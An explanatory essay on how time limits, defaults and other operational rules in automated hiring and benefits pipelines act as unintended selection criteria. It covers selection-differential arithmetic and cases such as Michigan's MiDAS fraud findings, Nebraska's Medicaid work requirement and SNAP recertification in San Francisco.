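# Selection criteria nobody chose: how the operational rules of automated pipelines decide outcomes

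## How an operational rule becomes a selection criterion

An automated pipeline is a series of software steps that takes in many cases and lets some of them through, such as job applications that lead to an interview, benefit claims that get paid, or an AI model's attempts at a task that are added to the data it learns from. Every pipeline needs operational rules for how long to wait for an answer, which files to accept and whom to take first. Suppose an employer's hiring software invites each promising applicant to choose an interview time and closes the file of anyone who hasn't chosen one within 48 hours. Some of those people could do the job well but reply on the third day. The employer ends up interviewing only people who reply quickly, though nobody there decided that fast repliers make better staff.

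The US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, gives applicants 48 hours to finish certain online assessments. The 48 hours start when the job announcement closes or when the invitation arrives. Anyone who misses the deadline is automatically rated "ineligible", a word that normally describes a person's qualifications, though a message code gives the unfinished assessment as the reason.

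An *operational rule*, such as a time limit, format, order or cap, keeps a pipeline running, but nobody states it as a standard of merit or need. The *stated criterion* is what the pipeline officially selects for, such as skill, eligibility or correctness. A *de facto criterion* is an attribute that changes the chance of selection, whether or not anyone intended it to. A *gate* is any point where a case can drop out of the pipeline. In the scheduling example, the 48-hour limit is the operational rule, skill is the stated criterion, and speed of reply is a de facto criterion.

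The software does not distinguish between stated criteria and operational rules. Workday, a widely used personnel system, lets an employer decline candidates automatically at any stage of recruiting. Its documentation gives the example of a stated criterion, declining people who are ineligible to work in the country where the job is. An employer can just as easily use an operational rule to reject applicants automatically.

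Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, study a closely related gap between the objective a system's designers wrote down and the one it pursues in practice. If a training pipeline rewards only the attempts that pass its gates, whatever helps an attempt pass becomes part of the real objective.

### The pipeline as a product of gates

Let S equal 1 if the pipeline selects a case and 0 if it does not. For a pipeline with four gates,

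S = A × F × R × C

where A is 1 if the answer arrives in time, F is 1 if the software can parse the file (read it and turn it into data), R is 1 if the case ranks within the available capacity, and C is 1 if its score clears the cut. A single zero makes the whole product zero. An outstanding score therefore cannot make up for a late reply, as it could if the employer added points together and docked a few for lateness. Of the four conditions only the score has to reflect the stated criterion. The rank might, if the software ranks by merit. It might also rank by time of arrival.

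Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) formalize the same structure in *Fair Pipelines*. A case reaches the final decision only if it passes every earlier stage, and otherwise the result is "FAIL". They model hiring as a filter with two stages, interview and offer, and examine how fairness at each stage carries over to the whole. Under certain assumptions, the ratios between the groups' chances at each stage multiply. If qualified members of one group are 1+ε times as likely as those of the other to get an interview, and 1+δ times as likely to be hired once interviewed, they are (1+ε)(1+δ) times as likely to pass the whole pipeline.

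Their toy example has 100 applicants, 90 from a majority and 10 from a minority, competing for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. In one version, minority applicants are three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, so they get 5 of the 20. At the hiring stage, they are a third as likely as majority interviewees to get a job. The expected number of minority hires is therefore 0.2 out of 2, or 10%, the same as the minority's share of the applicants. Someone who compared only the applicants with the hires would see no sign of selection by group, even though both stages selected strongly.

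The assumptions matter more for operational rules than for most gates. For the multiplication to hold, the first stage must be fair among people who are qualified *for the job*, but a first stage usually tests for something else. Bower and colleagues describe a candidate with the skills for the job whose résumé is poor because nobody taught them to write one. An interview stage can treat everyone with a good résumé alike and still pass an unfair result to the hiring stage. A response window is a purer case of the same problem, since it tests only for an early reply. Later gates cannot correct this, because the people it removed never reach them.

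Two of the four gates in the product also select cases differently from each other. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models selection as connected gates and distinguishes a threshold, which passes every case above a bar, from a rank rule, which passes the top few of a batch. Whether a case clears a threshold depends only on that case, while its rank also depends on which other cases remain. When a deadline comes before a rank rule, other applicants move up to replace those who dropped out, so the employer still conducts its usual twenty interviews and can't tell from the headcount that the deadline removed anyone.

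### Measuring what a gate selects

To find out whether a pipeline selects on some attribute z (skill, age, typing speed, anything that can be given a number), compare the average of z among the selected with its average among all who entered. The difference is the *selection differential*, a quantity that plant and animal breeders use for the same purpose. It equals

E[z | S=1] − E[z] = Cov(z, S) / E[S]

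The average of z among the selected is E[zS]/E[S]. Subtracting E[z], the average among everyone who entered, gives the differential, which is the shift in the average due to selection: (E[zS] − E[z]E[S])/E[S]. The numerator is the covariance of z and S, which measures how far z and selection go together across everyone who entered, and the denominator is the share who got through. The differential is zero if z and selection are unrelated and positive if cases with high z get through more often. A given covariance produces a bigger shift when few get through.

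To apply the formula to the scheduling message, suppose there are 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500. Both groups have the same spread of skill, and everyone is good enough for the job. Response times follow an exponential distribution, so a person who has not answered yet is equally likely to answer in the next hour no matter how long ago the message was sent. The fast group takes 24 hours on average and the slow group 48. The share of a group with mean response time m that answers within w hours is 1 − e^(−w/m).

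| Window | Fast group passes | Slow group passes | Impact ratio | Applicants dropped | Slow group's share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 86.5% | 63.2% | 0.73 | 252 | 42.2% |
| 72 hours | 95.0% | 77.7% | 0.82 | 136 | 45.0% |
| 120 hours | 99.3% | 91.8% | 0.92 | 44 | 48.0% |

The *impact ratio* is one group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the group that does best. With the 48-hour window, the software rejects a quarter of the applicants, all of whom are qualified. If z is 1 for members of the slow group and 0 for everyone else, the covariance between z and passing is −0.058 and the share passing is 0.748. The selection differential is therefore −0.078, which means the slow group falls from 50% of the pool to 42.2% of those who pass. The differential is far larger for response time, which averages 36 hours across all applicants and 18 hours among those who pass.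 It is zero for skill, because skill in this example is unrelated to response time, so the employer loses 252 qualified applicants without any gain in quality.

The loss also compounds if the pipeline sends more than one such message. With three 48-hour windows in a row, and response times that are independent from one message to the next, 65% of the fast group and 25% of the slow group remain in the pipeline, a slow-to-fast ratio of 0.39.

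The usual threshold for an impact ratio in the United States is the *four-fifths rule*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The 48-hour window's ratio of 0.73 is below that threshold, and the 72-hour window's ratio of 0.82 is above it. The ratio reaches four-fifths at about 66.5 hours. Nothing about the applicants changes at that point, so the rule is best treated as a rough warning. The rule also doesn't cover slow repliers as a group, so their ratio would become a legal matter only if slow replies were correlated with race, sex or ethnicity.

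The four-fifths ratio still works as arithmetic, but the rule's legal standing is weaker than it was. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. OPM (2026) then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its part of them. The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out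 that employers can still face liability for neutral rules with unequal effects even if the guidelines are rescinded.

A common check for bias, which economists call the outcome test, would miss this rule. Arbuzov considers evaluators who mark one group up by b and the other down by b, then apply the same bar to both. If the two groups are equally good on average, members of the disfavoured group who only just clear the bar are better than their favoured counterparts by 2bλ, where λ is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variation that reflects true quality. An investigator can look for this difference in later performance. The 48-hour window creates no such difference because it doesn't select on skill. Slow-group applicants who get through are exactly as skilled, on average, as fast-group applicants who get through, so their performance on the job would show no sign of bias.

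### Selection of and selection for

A selection differential shows that an attribute is associated with selection, but not why. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew this distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) using a child's toy. Balls of several sizes sit in a closed tube divided by layers with holes, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. When the tube is shaken, only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the lowest layer. There was selection *of* green balls, because green balls ended up at the bottom, but selection *for* smallness, because their size got them there. Painting a small ball red would not stop it from falling through, but making a green ball bigger would.

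The rule in the scheduling example selects for replying within 48 hours. The people selected may also be younger, more often in office jobs, or more likely to own a new phone, and each of these attributes will then show a selection differential. But an attribute is a de facto criterion only if it changes the chance of selection, which can be checked with the same test as in the paint example. If night work makes people answer late, then moving someone to the day shift would raise their chance, so night work is a de facto criterion that operates through reply speed. If people from one district mostly work nights, and the district makes no difference of its own, then the district is like the colour green in that it is correlated with being dropped but doesn't cause it.

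The distinction matters when choosing a fix. An employer that notices too few people from that district and advertises there more will get more applicants who work nights, but will drop them at the same rate. A longer window would make applicants less likely to be dropped for working nights.

Some rules lose cases without creating a selection criterion. Suppose a faulty mail server deletes 252 of the 1,000 invitations at random. The employer loses as many applicants as it did with the 48-hour window, but the deletion is unrelated to reply speed, group, skill or any other attribute, so its covariance with each is zero apart from chance. In this example, chance would typically change the slow group's share by about one percentage point, compared with nearly eight for the deadline. Random loss still harms the 252 people who miss an interview they should have had, but it doesn't systematically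 disadvantage any type of applicant. Someone who applies again has the same odds as everyone else, whereas a slow replier who applies again under the deadline faces the same disadvantage. This holds only if the loss is random with respect to the applicants' attributes, and real faults often are not. For example, a server that crashes every night loses the messages of people who write at night.

### Four origins

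An operational rule can become a selection criterion in four ways, and the selection differential does not show which one occurred. How the rule became a criterion affects who could have known about its effect, and therefore matters in the disputes about intention and blame once someone discovers it.

Sometimes an organisation picks a rule for its effect. *Why am I required to respond to interview requests within 72 hours?*, a help page from the recruitment platform TopHire, explains that candidates must accept or decline each request within that time because the company wants hiring to be fast and expects them to "move with expediency". Speed of reply is close to being a stated criterion here, and anyone who thinks it is a bad one can argue with the company.

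Probably more often, someone picks a rule to keep work moving without thinking about whom it will exclude. In a post on Oracle's customer forum entitled *Auto-move candidate after spending 'x' hours in certain phase and state*, an employer described giving candidates 72 hours, the same limit as TopHire's, to choose an interview slot before removing them and marking them "No Response". The employer treated the limit as a given and asked only how to automate the removal. This doesn't prove that nobody had considered the rule's effect, but the label could help the effect escape notice, because a candidate who answers in the eightieth hour is counted as someone who never answered.

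A third source is the software default, which an employer inherits without choosing. Automatic rejection is off until the employer turns it on, according to two vendors' help pages, Workstream's *Set up the Review stage* and AvatarFleet's *Auto-Reject Applications*. But an employer who turns it on in AvatarFleet inherits the vendor's definition of inactivity. The employer chooses how many days of inactivity to allow, while the vendor defines inactivity as time since the applicant last logged in. Someone who filled in every form on the first day and is waiting for a reply has no reason to log in again, and the software does not distinguish this person from one who took another job. AvatarFleet justifies the feature with the finding that applicants inactive for more than 45 days rarely become employees. That may well be true, but it would also be true if employers were slow to review those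 applications.

Finally, two rules can together produce an effect that neither would produce alone. Fountain's *Idle Move Rule* describes a feature that moves idle applicants to another stage, such as rejection, after a period that the employer sets. The software makes these moves once a day, between 9 and 10 in the morning in the applicant's time zone. Suppose an employer rejects applicants after two idle days, counted from the hour they enter the stage. An applicant who enters at 8 on Monday morning reaches the limit at 8 on Wednesday and is rejected by 10, after about 50 hours. One who enters at 11 on Monday morning reaches the limit just after Wednesday's check and is not rejected until Thursday morning, after about 70 hours. For an applicant in the slow group from the earlier example, the extra 20 hours raise the chance of answering in time from roughly 64% to 77%. The hour of arrival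 has become a de facto selection criterion, although neither the two-day limit nor the daily check would separate the two applicants on its own.

Workday's software evaluates rules in the order in which the employer added them. If one rule would advance a candidate and another would decline them, the outcome may depend on which rule the employer happened to add first.

Designers can catch such combinations in advance. A federal agency may cap the number of applicants for a vacancy, and the announcement then closes early if the cap is reached. Because the assessment deadline can run from the closing date, an early close could have left applicants less time to finish. OPM prevents this by letting them keep the full assessment window from the original schedule.

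## Response windows: when an unanswered request becomes a refusal

A *response window* is the time a person has to answer a request before the system acts without the answer. The 48-hour limit in the scheduling example is one. Public benefit programmes use them too, with health insurance or rent money at stake instead of an interview.

In a benefits office, the process usually starts with a data match. The software checks a person's record against other databases, such as employers' wage reports, to confirm that the person still qualifies. The match can fail because the person is ineligible or because a database is incomplete or out of date. When it fails, the software sends a notice asking for proof by a deadline. If no answer is on file by then, the software applies a default outcome. When the default is refusal, the result is a *procedural denial*, which means the person is refused or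 loses benefits because the process was incomplete, not because they were found ineligible.

Somebody has to choose what happens by default when a recipient doesn't answer. The office can continue the benefit, stop it, or treat the silence as an admission of wrongdoing. This choice matters at least as much as the length of the response window. Suppose an office sends 1,000 notices, 700 of them to eligible people. Among both eligible and ineligible recipients, 60% answer within 10 days and 80% within 30. Everyone who answers gets a correct decision.

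| Window | People who don't answer | Eligible people who lose the benefit if silence means denial | Ineligible people who keep it if silence means continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| 30 days | 200 | 140 | 60 |

Tripling the response window halves wrongful losses. Changing the default prevents all of them, but the office then pays 60 or 120 people who don't qualify. If the office treats silence as fraud, it accuses everyone who didn't answer, including those who are eligible.

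The assumption that eligible and ineligible people answer equally often probably overstates how many silent people are eligible. Someone who has moved to another state, or found a job with health insurance, has little reason to fill in a form, and this is the best argument for stopping benefits when nobody replies. Let p be the share of silent people who are eligible, L the harm of wrongly stopping a benefit and C the harm of wrongly paying one. Continuing does less harm when pL > (1 − p)C. With p at 0.7, as in the table, stopping is the better default only if a wrongful payment does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. With p at 0.3, continuing is the better default only if a wrongful stop does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. To estimate p, an office needs to follow up with people who didn't answer.

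The window also selects for people who have the means to answer. They need a current address to receive the notice, and they must read its language well enough to understand it. They need payslips or a doctor's letter to prove their case, a phone or a portal account to send the proof, and free time to do it all before the deadline. As with the gates described earlier, the probabilities of completing each step multiply. If each of five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 59% of people answer on time.

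### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency made accusation its default outcome. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched for discrepancies between what people had told the agency and what employers had reported. Some of the discrepancies came from the system's own arithmetic, because MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. A person who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would then seem to have been earning wages while on benefits.

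A discrepancy triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system issued a finding of fraud if the claimant did not answer within ten days. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had no reason to open once their benefits had ended. The agency demanded the money back along with a fine of up to four times the amount, and could collect both by taking wages and tax refunds.

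Silence is evidence of fraud only to the extent that fraudsters stay silent more often than honest people do. Suppose 10% of the people MiDAS flagged had committed fraud. Suppose also that most of the questionnaires sat unread, so that 95% of the fraudsters and 90% of the honest people failed to answer. Fraudsters would then make up 10.5% of those who didn't answer, so the agency would have learned almost nothing about whether someone had committed fraud from ten days without a reply.

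The agency stopped the fully automatic decisions in August 2015 and reviewed the cases. An early review of about 22,000 found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The fuller review, which Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, covered 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone, with an error rate of 85%, and 22,589 in which staff had some part, with an error rate of 44%. That makes roughly 44,000 wrong findings in total. The gap between the two rates suggests that human involvement helped, though nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and 44% is still a high error rate. The figures also don't separate errors caused by the default from errors caused by faulty matching. Replies might have corrected many of the bad matches, but how many is unknown.

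People sued after the state seized their money, and in 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. That October, the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

### Nebraska: thirty days to prove an exemption

A 2025 federal law requires many adults on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, to show that they work or have a reason not to. The rule applies from January 2027 to people who gained coverage when states expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults. Nebraska started early, on 1 May 2026, and the rule covers about 70,000 people there. They must work, volunteer or take part in a work programme for 80 hours in a month, study at least half-time, or earn $580 in a month. Parents of children aged 13 or younger, people who are "medically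 frail" and several other groups are exempt.

According to *Work Requirements*, guidance from Nebraska's health department (DHHS), the state first checks its own data. If the data confirm that someone qualifies, they get an approval notice and don't need to do anything. Everyone else gets a notice and a form, and has 30 days from receiving the notice to provide the information online, by phone, by mail or in person. Anyone who doesn't may lose coverage or have their application denied.

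Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs in July that the automatic check confirms about 74% of members without asking them for anything. That is more than the department had expected. In Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*, the department estimated that 60–72% of members were probably already meeting the requirement, and that about 40% earned at least $580 a month.

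Some ways of qualifying are better recorded in databases than others. Wages are recorded, but volunteering and caring for a disabled relative mostly aren't, so the state has a declaration form for people in those situations. For medical exemptions, the state looks for records of a diagnosis and signs of severity, such as a hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair. A person who is just as ill but hasn't seen a doctor lately has no such record. People without the right records have to answer a letter within 30 days to keep their insurance, even if they satisfy the law as well as those who don't have to.

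A request can also fail to arrive without anyone noticing. Before the rules began, Nebraska DHHS told members in its *Notice of Medicaid Work Requirements* (2025) that it needed nothing from them if they received no request. This is sensible advice for the three-quarters whom the data confirm, but a member whose request went to an old address could wrongly conclude that no response was needed.

The advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed counts 557 applications denied and 533 people dropped through August, a total of 1,090, in *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*. Joan Alker analyses the state's first data by reason in *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026). The state attributed 92% of the losses at renewal to a failure to provide requested information, and 84% of the denials of applications were clearly procedural.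 Applying these percentages to Appleseed's counts gives about 490 members and 470 applicants, or 88% of the total.

Alker concludes that the vast majority lost their coverage because of red tape, not because they failed to work or qualify for an exemption. The data don't quite establish that. They show that the state had no answer on file, and some of the people who didn't answer may not have qualified. Their p is unknown until someone contacts them. But the state can't claim that the rule removed people who weren't working either, because in roughly nine cases out of ten it never found out whether they were.

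A further 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for what the state calls "any other reason", which may include missing paperwork. If missing paperwork accounted for a quarter of them, the total of 1,090 would double.

In NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), a health department spokesman called the rollout "very successful," noting that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion and that 93% of existing members kept their coverage. Both figures are compatible with the critics' numbers, which have a different denominator because the critics are asking why people lost coverage rather than how many kept it. The 86% also seems to leave out the unexplained group. If the other 14% are the 557 denied applicants, the state was counting about 4,000 applicants, fewer than the 4,434.

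Applicants seem to fare worse than members, partly because the state looks back over a shorter period for them. An applicant who relies on work to qualify must have worked at least 80 hours in the calendar month before applying. A member needs only one such month since the last renewal, usually a year earlier. Someone with irregular work who reaches 80 hours in one month out of five, at random, has a 20% chance of qualifying as an applicant and a 93% chance as a member with twelve months to draw on. In 2027 renewals will come every six months, which will cut the member's chance to 74% and double the number of times a year that a letter can get lost.

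Gonshorowski said that staff review every denial several times before it goes out. These reviews should catch a misfiled form or a wage record the software missed. They are much less likely to reveal that a letter never arrived, because the file of someone who received nothing can look the same as that of someone who ignored the request.

Gonshorowski also called the number of appeals the "ultimate bellwether" of whether the process works. In late July it stood at zero, since nobody had yet lost coverage. Dan Gorenstein, who was interviewing him, objected that some people who wrongly lose coverage will never appeal. The objection is strong for this rule because appealing involves another form and another deadline, and these people didn't get through the first one. A low count could mean few errors, or errors that fell on people who don't answer letters. Gonshorowski replied that the aim is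 to reach people before they need to appeal.

The state has had difficulty reaching them. It sent more than 75,000 letters, 38,000 text messages and 10,000 emails, and ran radio and television advertisements. When a *Tradeoffs* producer tested the state's helpline, she called several times before reaching a person, waited about half an hour, lost the connection once and had trouble with the Spanish-language line.

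Some people couldn't find out whether the rule applied to them. Appleseed reports that a state employee told a legally blind mother in Lincoln she would lose coverage when her youngest child turned 14. She considered having a medically necessary port removed while she was still insured. She and her lawyer spent more than an hour on the phone before learning that she wasn't in the expansion group. Neither the state's portal nor its notices show which group a person belongs to.

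In another case, a 64-year-old man in Omaha learned that he had lost his insurance when the hospital called about his appointments. He had kidney cancer, diabetes and chronic lung disease, and had recently left a drug treatment programme. He cancelled a CT scan. Appleseed says the lapse delayed his treatment by more than two months, and that his insurer resolved the matter because he had turned 65. Several of his conditions look like grounds for an exemption that the data check missed. One case can't show how often the check misses such people, but it does show that no later step was certain to catch the mistake.

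On 13 November 2026 the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gave states the option, through 30 June 2027, to keep checking whether people meet the work requirement without denying or disenrolling otherwise eligible people solely because they haven't met it. States that take the option would still use the data match, the notice and the form, but would no longer refuse coverage to otherwise eligible people who don't respond. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) concludes that many people who would have lost coverage because they couldn't navigate the process will keep it for now. States have until 11 December to decide, according to *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026).

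The deferral could also supply the missing figure, which is how many of the people who didn't reply qualified for coverage. A state that keeps sending requests while continuing coverage can follow up with them and find out before anyone loses access to a doctor.

### One missing reply for a whole household

In 2023, a fault in Medicaid software meant that one unanswered letter could end a whole family's coverage. States were restarting renewals after suspending most of them during the pandemic. Federal rules required states to first try to renew each person using existing data, but many systems checked the household as a unit. If the data didn't confirm one member's eligibility, the software sent the family a renewal form. If the form didn't come back, the software ended coverage for everyone, including people whom the data had already shown to be eligible.

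Children were the most at risk of losing coverage they still qualified for, because Medicaid's income limits are usually higher for them than for their parents. A pay rise could push a mother over the adult limit while leaving her son well within his. The system would fail to renew her coverage and send her a form. If she didn't return it because she correctly believed she no longer qualified, the system would drop them both.

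A child's risk of losing coverage can depend on whether the system tests each person separately or the household as a whole. Suppose the system can confirm any one person's eligibility from the data with probability 0.8, independently of the rest of the family, and that 70% of households return the form when they get one. A child tested alone keeps coverage with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. If a household of four is tested together, the system confirms all four members with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the child keeps coverage with probability 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.7 = 0.82. The same child's risk of losing coverage triples from 6% to 18%. The gap would be narrower in practice because relatives' records are not independent, but household size still becomes a de facto criterion, and each child in a larger family runs a greater risk.

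Federal officials wrote to every state about the problem in August 2023. The following month they announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had the fault in their systems, and that nearly half a million people, many of them children, would get their coverage back. The states also had to stop procedural disenrolments of the people affected until they had fixed their systems. A longer response window would have been a poor remedy, since the people who wrongly lost coverage should not have needed to respond.

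### Interview bookings, timed tests and recorded interviews

Employers use the same mechanism, with less at stake in each case and fewer safeguards. Those that set the 48- and 72-hour booking limits described earlier treat silence as withdrawal. Applicants who miss the deadline usually can't appeal, and often can't find out that it was the reason they were rejected. Employers have little incentive to investigate missed deadlines, because another applicant takes the slot.

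Online assessments often set two time limits. The applicant must start within a few days and then finish within a set number of minutes. Suppose a test has 30 questions and a 20-minute limit, which allows 40 seconds a question. A blind applicant whose screen reader makes each question take 60 seconds will reach only 20 of the 30, and can score at most 67% even with every answer right. If the pass mark is 70%, this person fails because of reading speed, but the employer's records show a low score in whatever the test was meant to measure. A missed booking, by contrast, is recorded as a missed booking.

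The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which can include extra time on a test. But the applicant has to ask, and the response window may keep running while the employer considers the request. If the window is 48 hours and the employer takes three days to reply, the applicant misses the deadline before getting an answer.

In a one-way video interview, the applicant records answers to preset questions, usually with a fixed time for each, and no interviewer is there to repeat a question or notice that the sound has failed. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies video interview software, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning because automatic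 captions are unreliable, Intuit refused, and she was later rejected with feedback advising her to practise "active listening". Both companies deny the allegations. Her complaint is more about the form of the interview than its deadline, but a timed recording gives an applicant little chance to resolve such a problem as it arises.

Good public figures on how many applicants abandon one-way interviews are hard to find. The closest careful measurement comes from a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), which assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. About 5% of those who got the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it, and technical problems disrupted about 7%. Even so, the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than the human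 ones. A one-way interview, with a recording and a countdown, may put off more people than the live conversation the AI held in this experiment.

### Safer defaults, more contact and a clock that can stop

Nebraska already uses a safer default for one group. It automatically exempts people from the work requirement for the months when they lived in any of 14 counties during a spell of high unemployment, wildfire or severe weather. If someone from one of these counties has already lost coverage over the requirement, the state reprocesses the case without waiting to hear from them. Someone who was in hospital during the same month also qualifies for a hardship exemption, but has to submit a declaration. The difference is partly that the state already knows where its members live. But its insurance programme also pays for many of those hospital stays, so the state could probably grant some of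 those exemptions automatically too.

When its data are insufficient, a state can accept a person's own statement in place of documents. This leaves the person with less to do, but they still have to respond. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reports that 29 of 43 states surveyed planned to accept self-declaration, nine were considering it and five had decided against it. A state can check a sample afterwards for false declarations, which puts the work on the office instead of on every honest applicant. CMS wants states to verify the declarations, but the Georgetown centre considers that contrary to the law. For medical conditions, at least, a person's own word will be enough in most states during 2027, according to HIVMA's *Medicaid work requirements* (2026), a guide for HIV clinics.

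Repeated contact helps only if one attempt can succeed when another fails. If each of three messages has an independent 60% chance of reaching someone, the chance that at least one arrives is 94%, but three letters to the same outdated address will all fail. A text message or phone call is therefore more useful than a second letter, but Nebraska sends its outreach texts and emails only to members who have opted in, and it sent about half as many texts as letters. During the 2023 renewals, Congress required states that took extra Medicaid funding to try more than one method of reaching a person before ending their coverage over returned mail.

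CMS now urges states to explain in each notice what they have already verified, what is still missing and how to respond. It also tells them to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting data. Such a test might have exposed the household error before it affected any children.

Finally, an organization can suspend the deadline when the applicant didn't cause the delay. An employer can do this while it considers a request for extra time, and a benefits office can do it while its helpline is down or a document sits in its own queue. Medicaid has two rules that work similarly after the deadline has passed, though neither helps a person who never learns that there was a form to return. A member who appeals before coverage ends can usually keep it until the hearing. For most people who lose coverage because they didn't return a renewal form, the state must reconsider the case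 without a new application if the form arrives within 90 days.

Defaults are a harder problem for employers, because they can't interview someone who never books a time. They can still keep the candidate's file open and offer the next free slot. This is easy when an employer hires for the same job all year, and much harder when there is one vacancy and other candidates are waiting.

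## Whom missed deadlines screen out

The main defence of procedural hurdles, such as ending a benefit when nobody replies, is that people who really need the money will make the effort to keep it. On this view, the paperwork mostly discourages people who would hardly miss the benefit, so a missed deadline is a rough sign of low need. Economists have tested this argument.

### The argument for ordeals

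An *ordeal* is a burden that people must bear to get a benefit and that does nobody any good in itself. Eyal and Herlitz, who write about the ethics of ordeals, list long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from healthcare. The classic argument for ordeals comes from Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). Suppose a benefit would add 100 units to one person's well-being and only 10 to another's, and the government can't tell the two apart. If the trouble of claiming takes away 11 units, the needier person still gains 89 by claiming, while the other would lose 1 and so doesn't claim.

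Their fuller model has two workers. A earns 2 for each unit of effort and B earns 1. The government wants to move money from A to B but can observe only income, so A could work less and pose as poor. If B's earnings are unrestricted, posing becomes worthwhile for A once the transfer exceeds 1.25. If the government pays only people who earn no more than 3.6, which is less than B would choose to earn, posing becomes less attractive to A and the transfer can rise to 1.575. B's well-being rises from 3.454 to 3.500 despite the restriction.

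B gains only because the transfer rises. If the restriction applied but the transfer stayed at 1.25, B's well-being would fall to 3.435. A benefits office that drops people for missing deadlines doesn't normally pay the others more, so those who meet the deadlines bear the burden of doing so without this compensation.

The argument also depends on whom the hurdle burdens most. An equal burden is enough when the gains differ as much as 100 and 10. When the gains are closer, the hurdle must burden needy people less than others. An hour in a queue may meet this condition, because a well-paid person gives up more wages to stand in it. But *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that, in the same kind of model, a hurdle keeps out the people it was supposed to favour if it takes mental effort and people with low earning power find it harder.

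Finally, an ordeal sorts people only if they decide whether the benefit is worth the trouble. People can see a queue and choose whether to join it, but someone who forgot a deadline or never received the letter made no such choice. Nichols and Zeckhauser caution that their two-person examples probably overstate the gains, and that any workable restriction will deny benefits to some of the people it is meant to help.

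### San Francisco: a deadline that depended on chance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps low-income households in the United States buy groceries. Recipients must regularly *recertify*, or prove again that they qualify. According to *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025), a government-commissioned study of selected states estimated that 17–28% of households left the programme and came back within four months in a given year. Such quick returns suggest that many had qualified all along, though some may have had a brief rise in income.

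Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, tested this in San Francisco. Each household had to send in a form and proof of income and complete an interview by the last day of the month. The interview was meant to help people with the paperwork, not to decide eligibility, but federal rules made it compulsory. To spread the work through the month, staff went down the list of cases assigning interview dates in order, and started again from the first date when they ran out. With 20 dates, cases 1, 21 and 41 would get the earliest one. A household that missed its interview therefore had between a few days and four weeks to arrange another, depending on its place in the list.

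Across 39,360 recertifications between November 2014 and November 2016, each day's delay in the assigned interview date lowered the chance of success by 0.38 percentage points. Households assigned the earliest date were 10.6 points more likely to succeed than those assigned the latest, a gap equal to 22% of the average success rate of 48%. Some of the households that failed must therefore have been eligible, since the date would otherwise have made no difference. Households with early interviews also received their paperwork two or three days sooner, but adjusting for this barely changed the result. The interview schedule became a de facto criterion only in combination with a deadline, as did the daily check in Fountain's hiring software.

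The households that lost benefits because of a late interview date were about as needy as the average recipient. A late date harmed households on the maximum benefit as much as the rest, and when Homonoff and Somerville compared households by dollar amount instead, it did more harm to those with larger benefits. The deadline seems to have screened out inattentive households. People with late interviews had more to lose by missing them but were no more likely to attend the original appointment, and only 6% of households rescheduled in advance. A late date also mattered less for households that had signed up for text messages, but the difference was only marginally significant, and people who sign up may be better organised anyway.

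About three-quarters of the households that failed because of a late date returned to SNAP, typically within weeks, and may have lost as little as $35. The other quarter stayed off for at least a year, which could cost a single person up to $2,300 and a family of four up to $7,700.

Wage records also give a rough estimate of p, the share of silent people who still qualify. Among households that failed recertification for any reason and stayed off SNAP for a year, 85% had wages below the programme's gross income limit when they failed, and 58% had no wages at all. These figures overstate eligibility somewhat because they leave out income such as Social Security. Gray, cited by Homonoff and Somerville, estimates that roughly half of the cases that leave SNAP for more than a month are still eligible. If p is one half, an office should continue benefits by default whenever wrongly stopping them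 does more harm than wrongly paying them.

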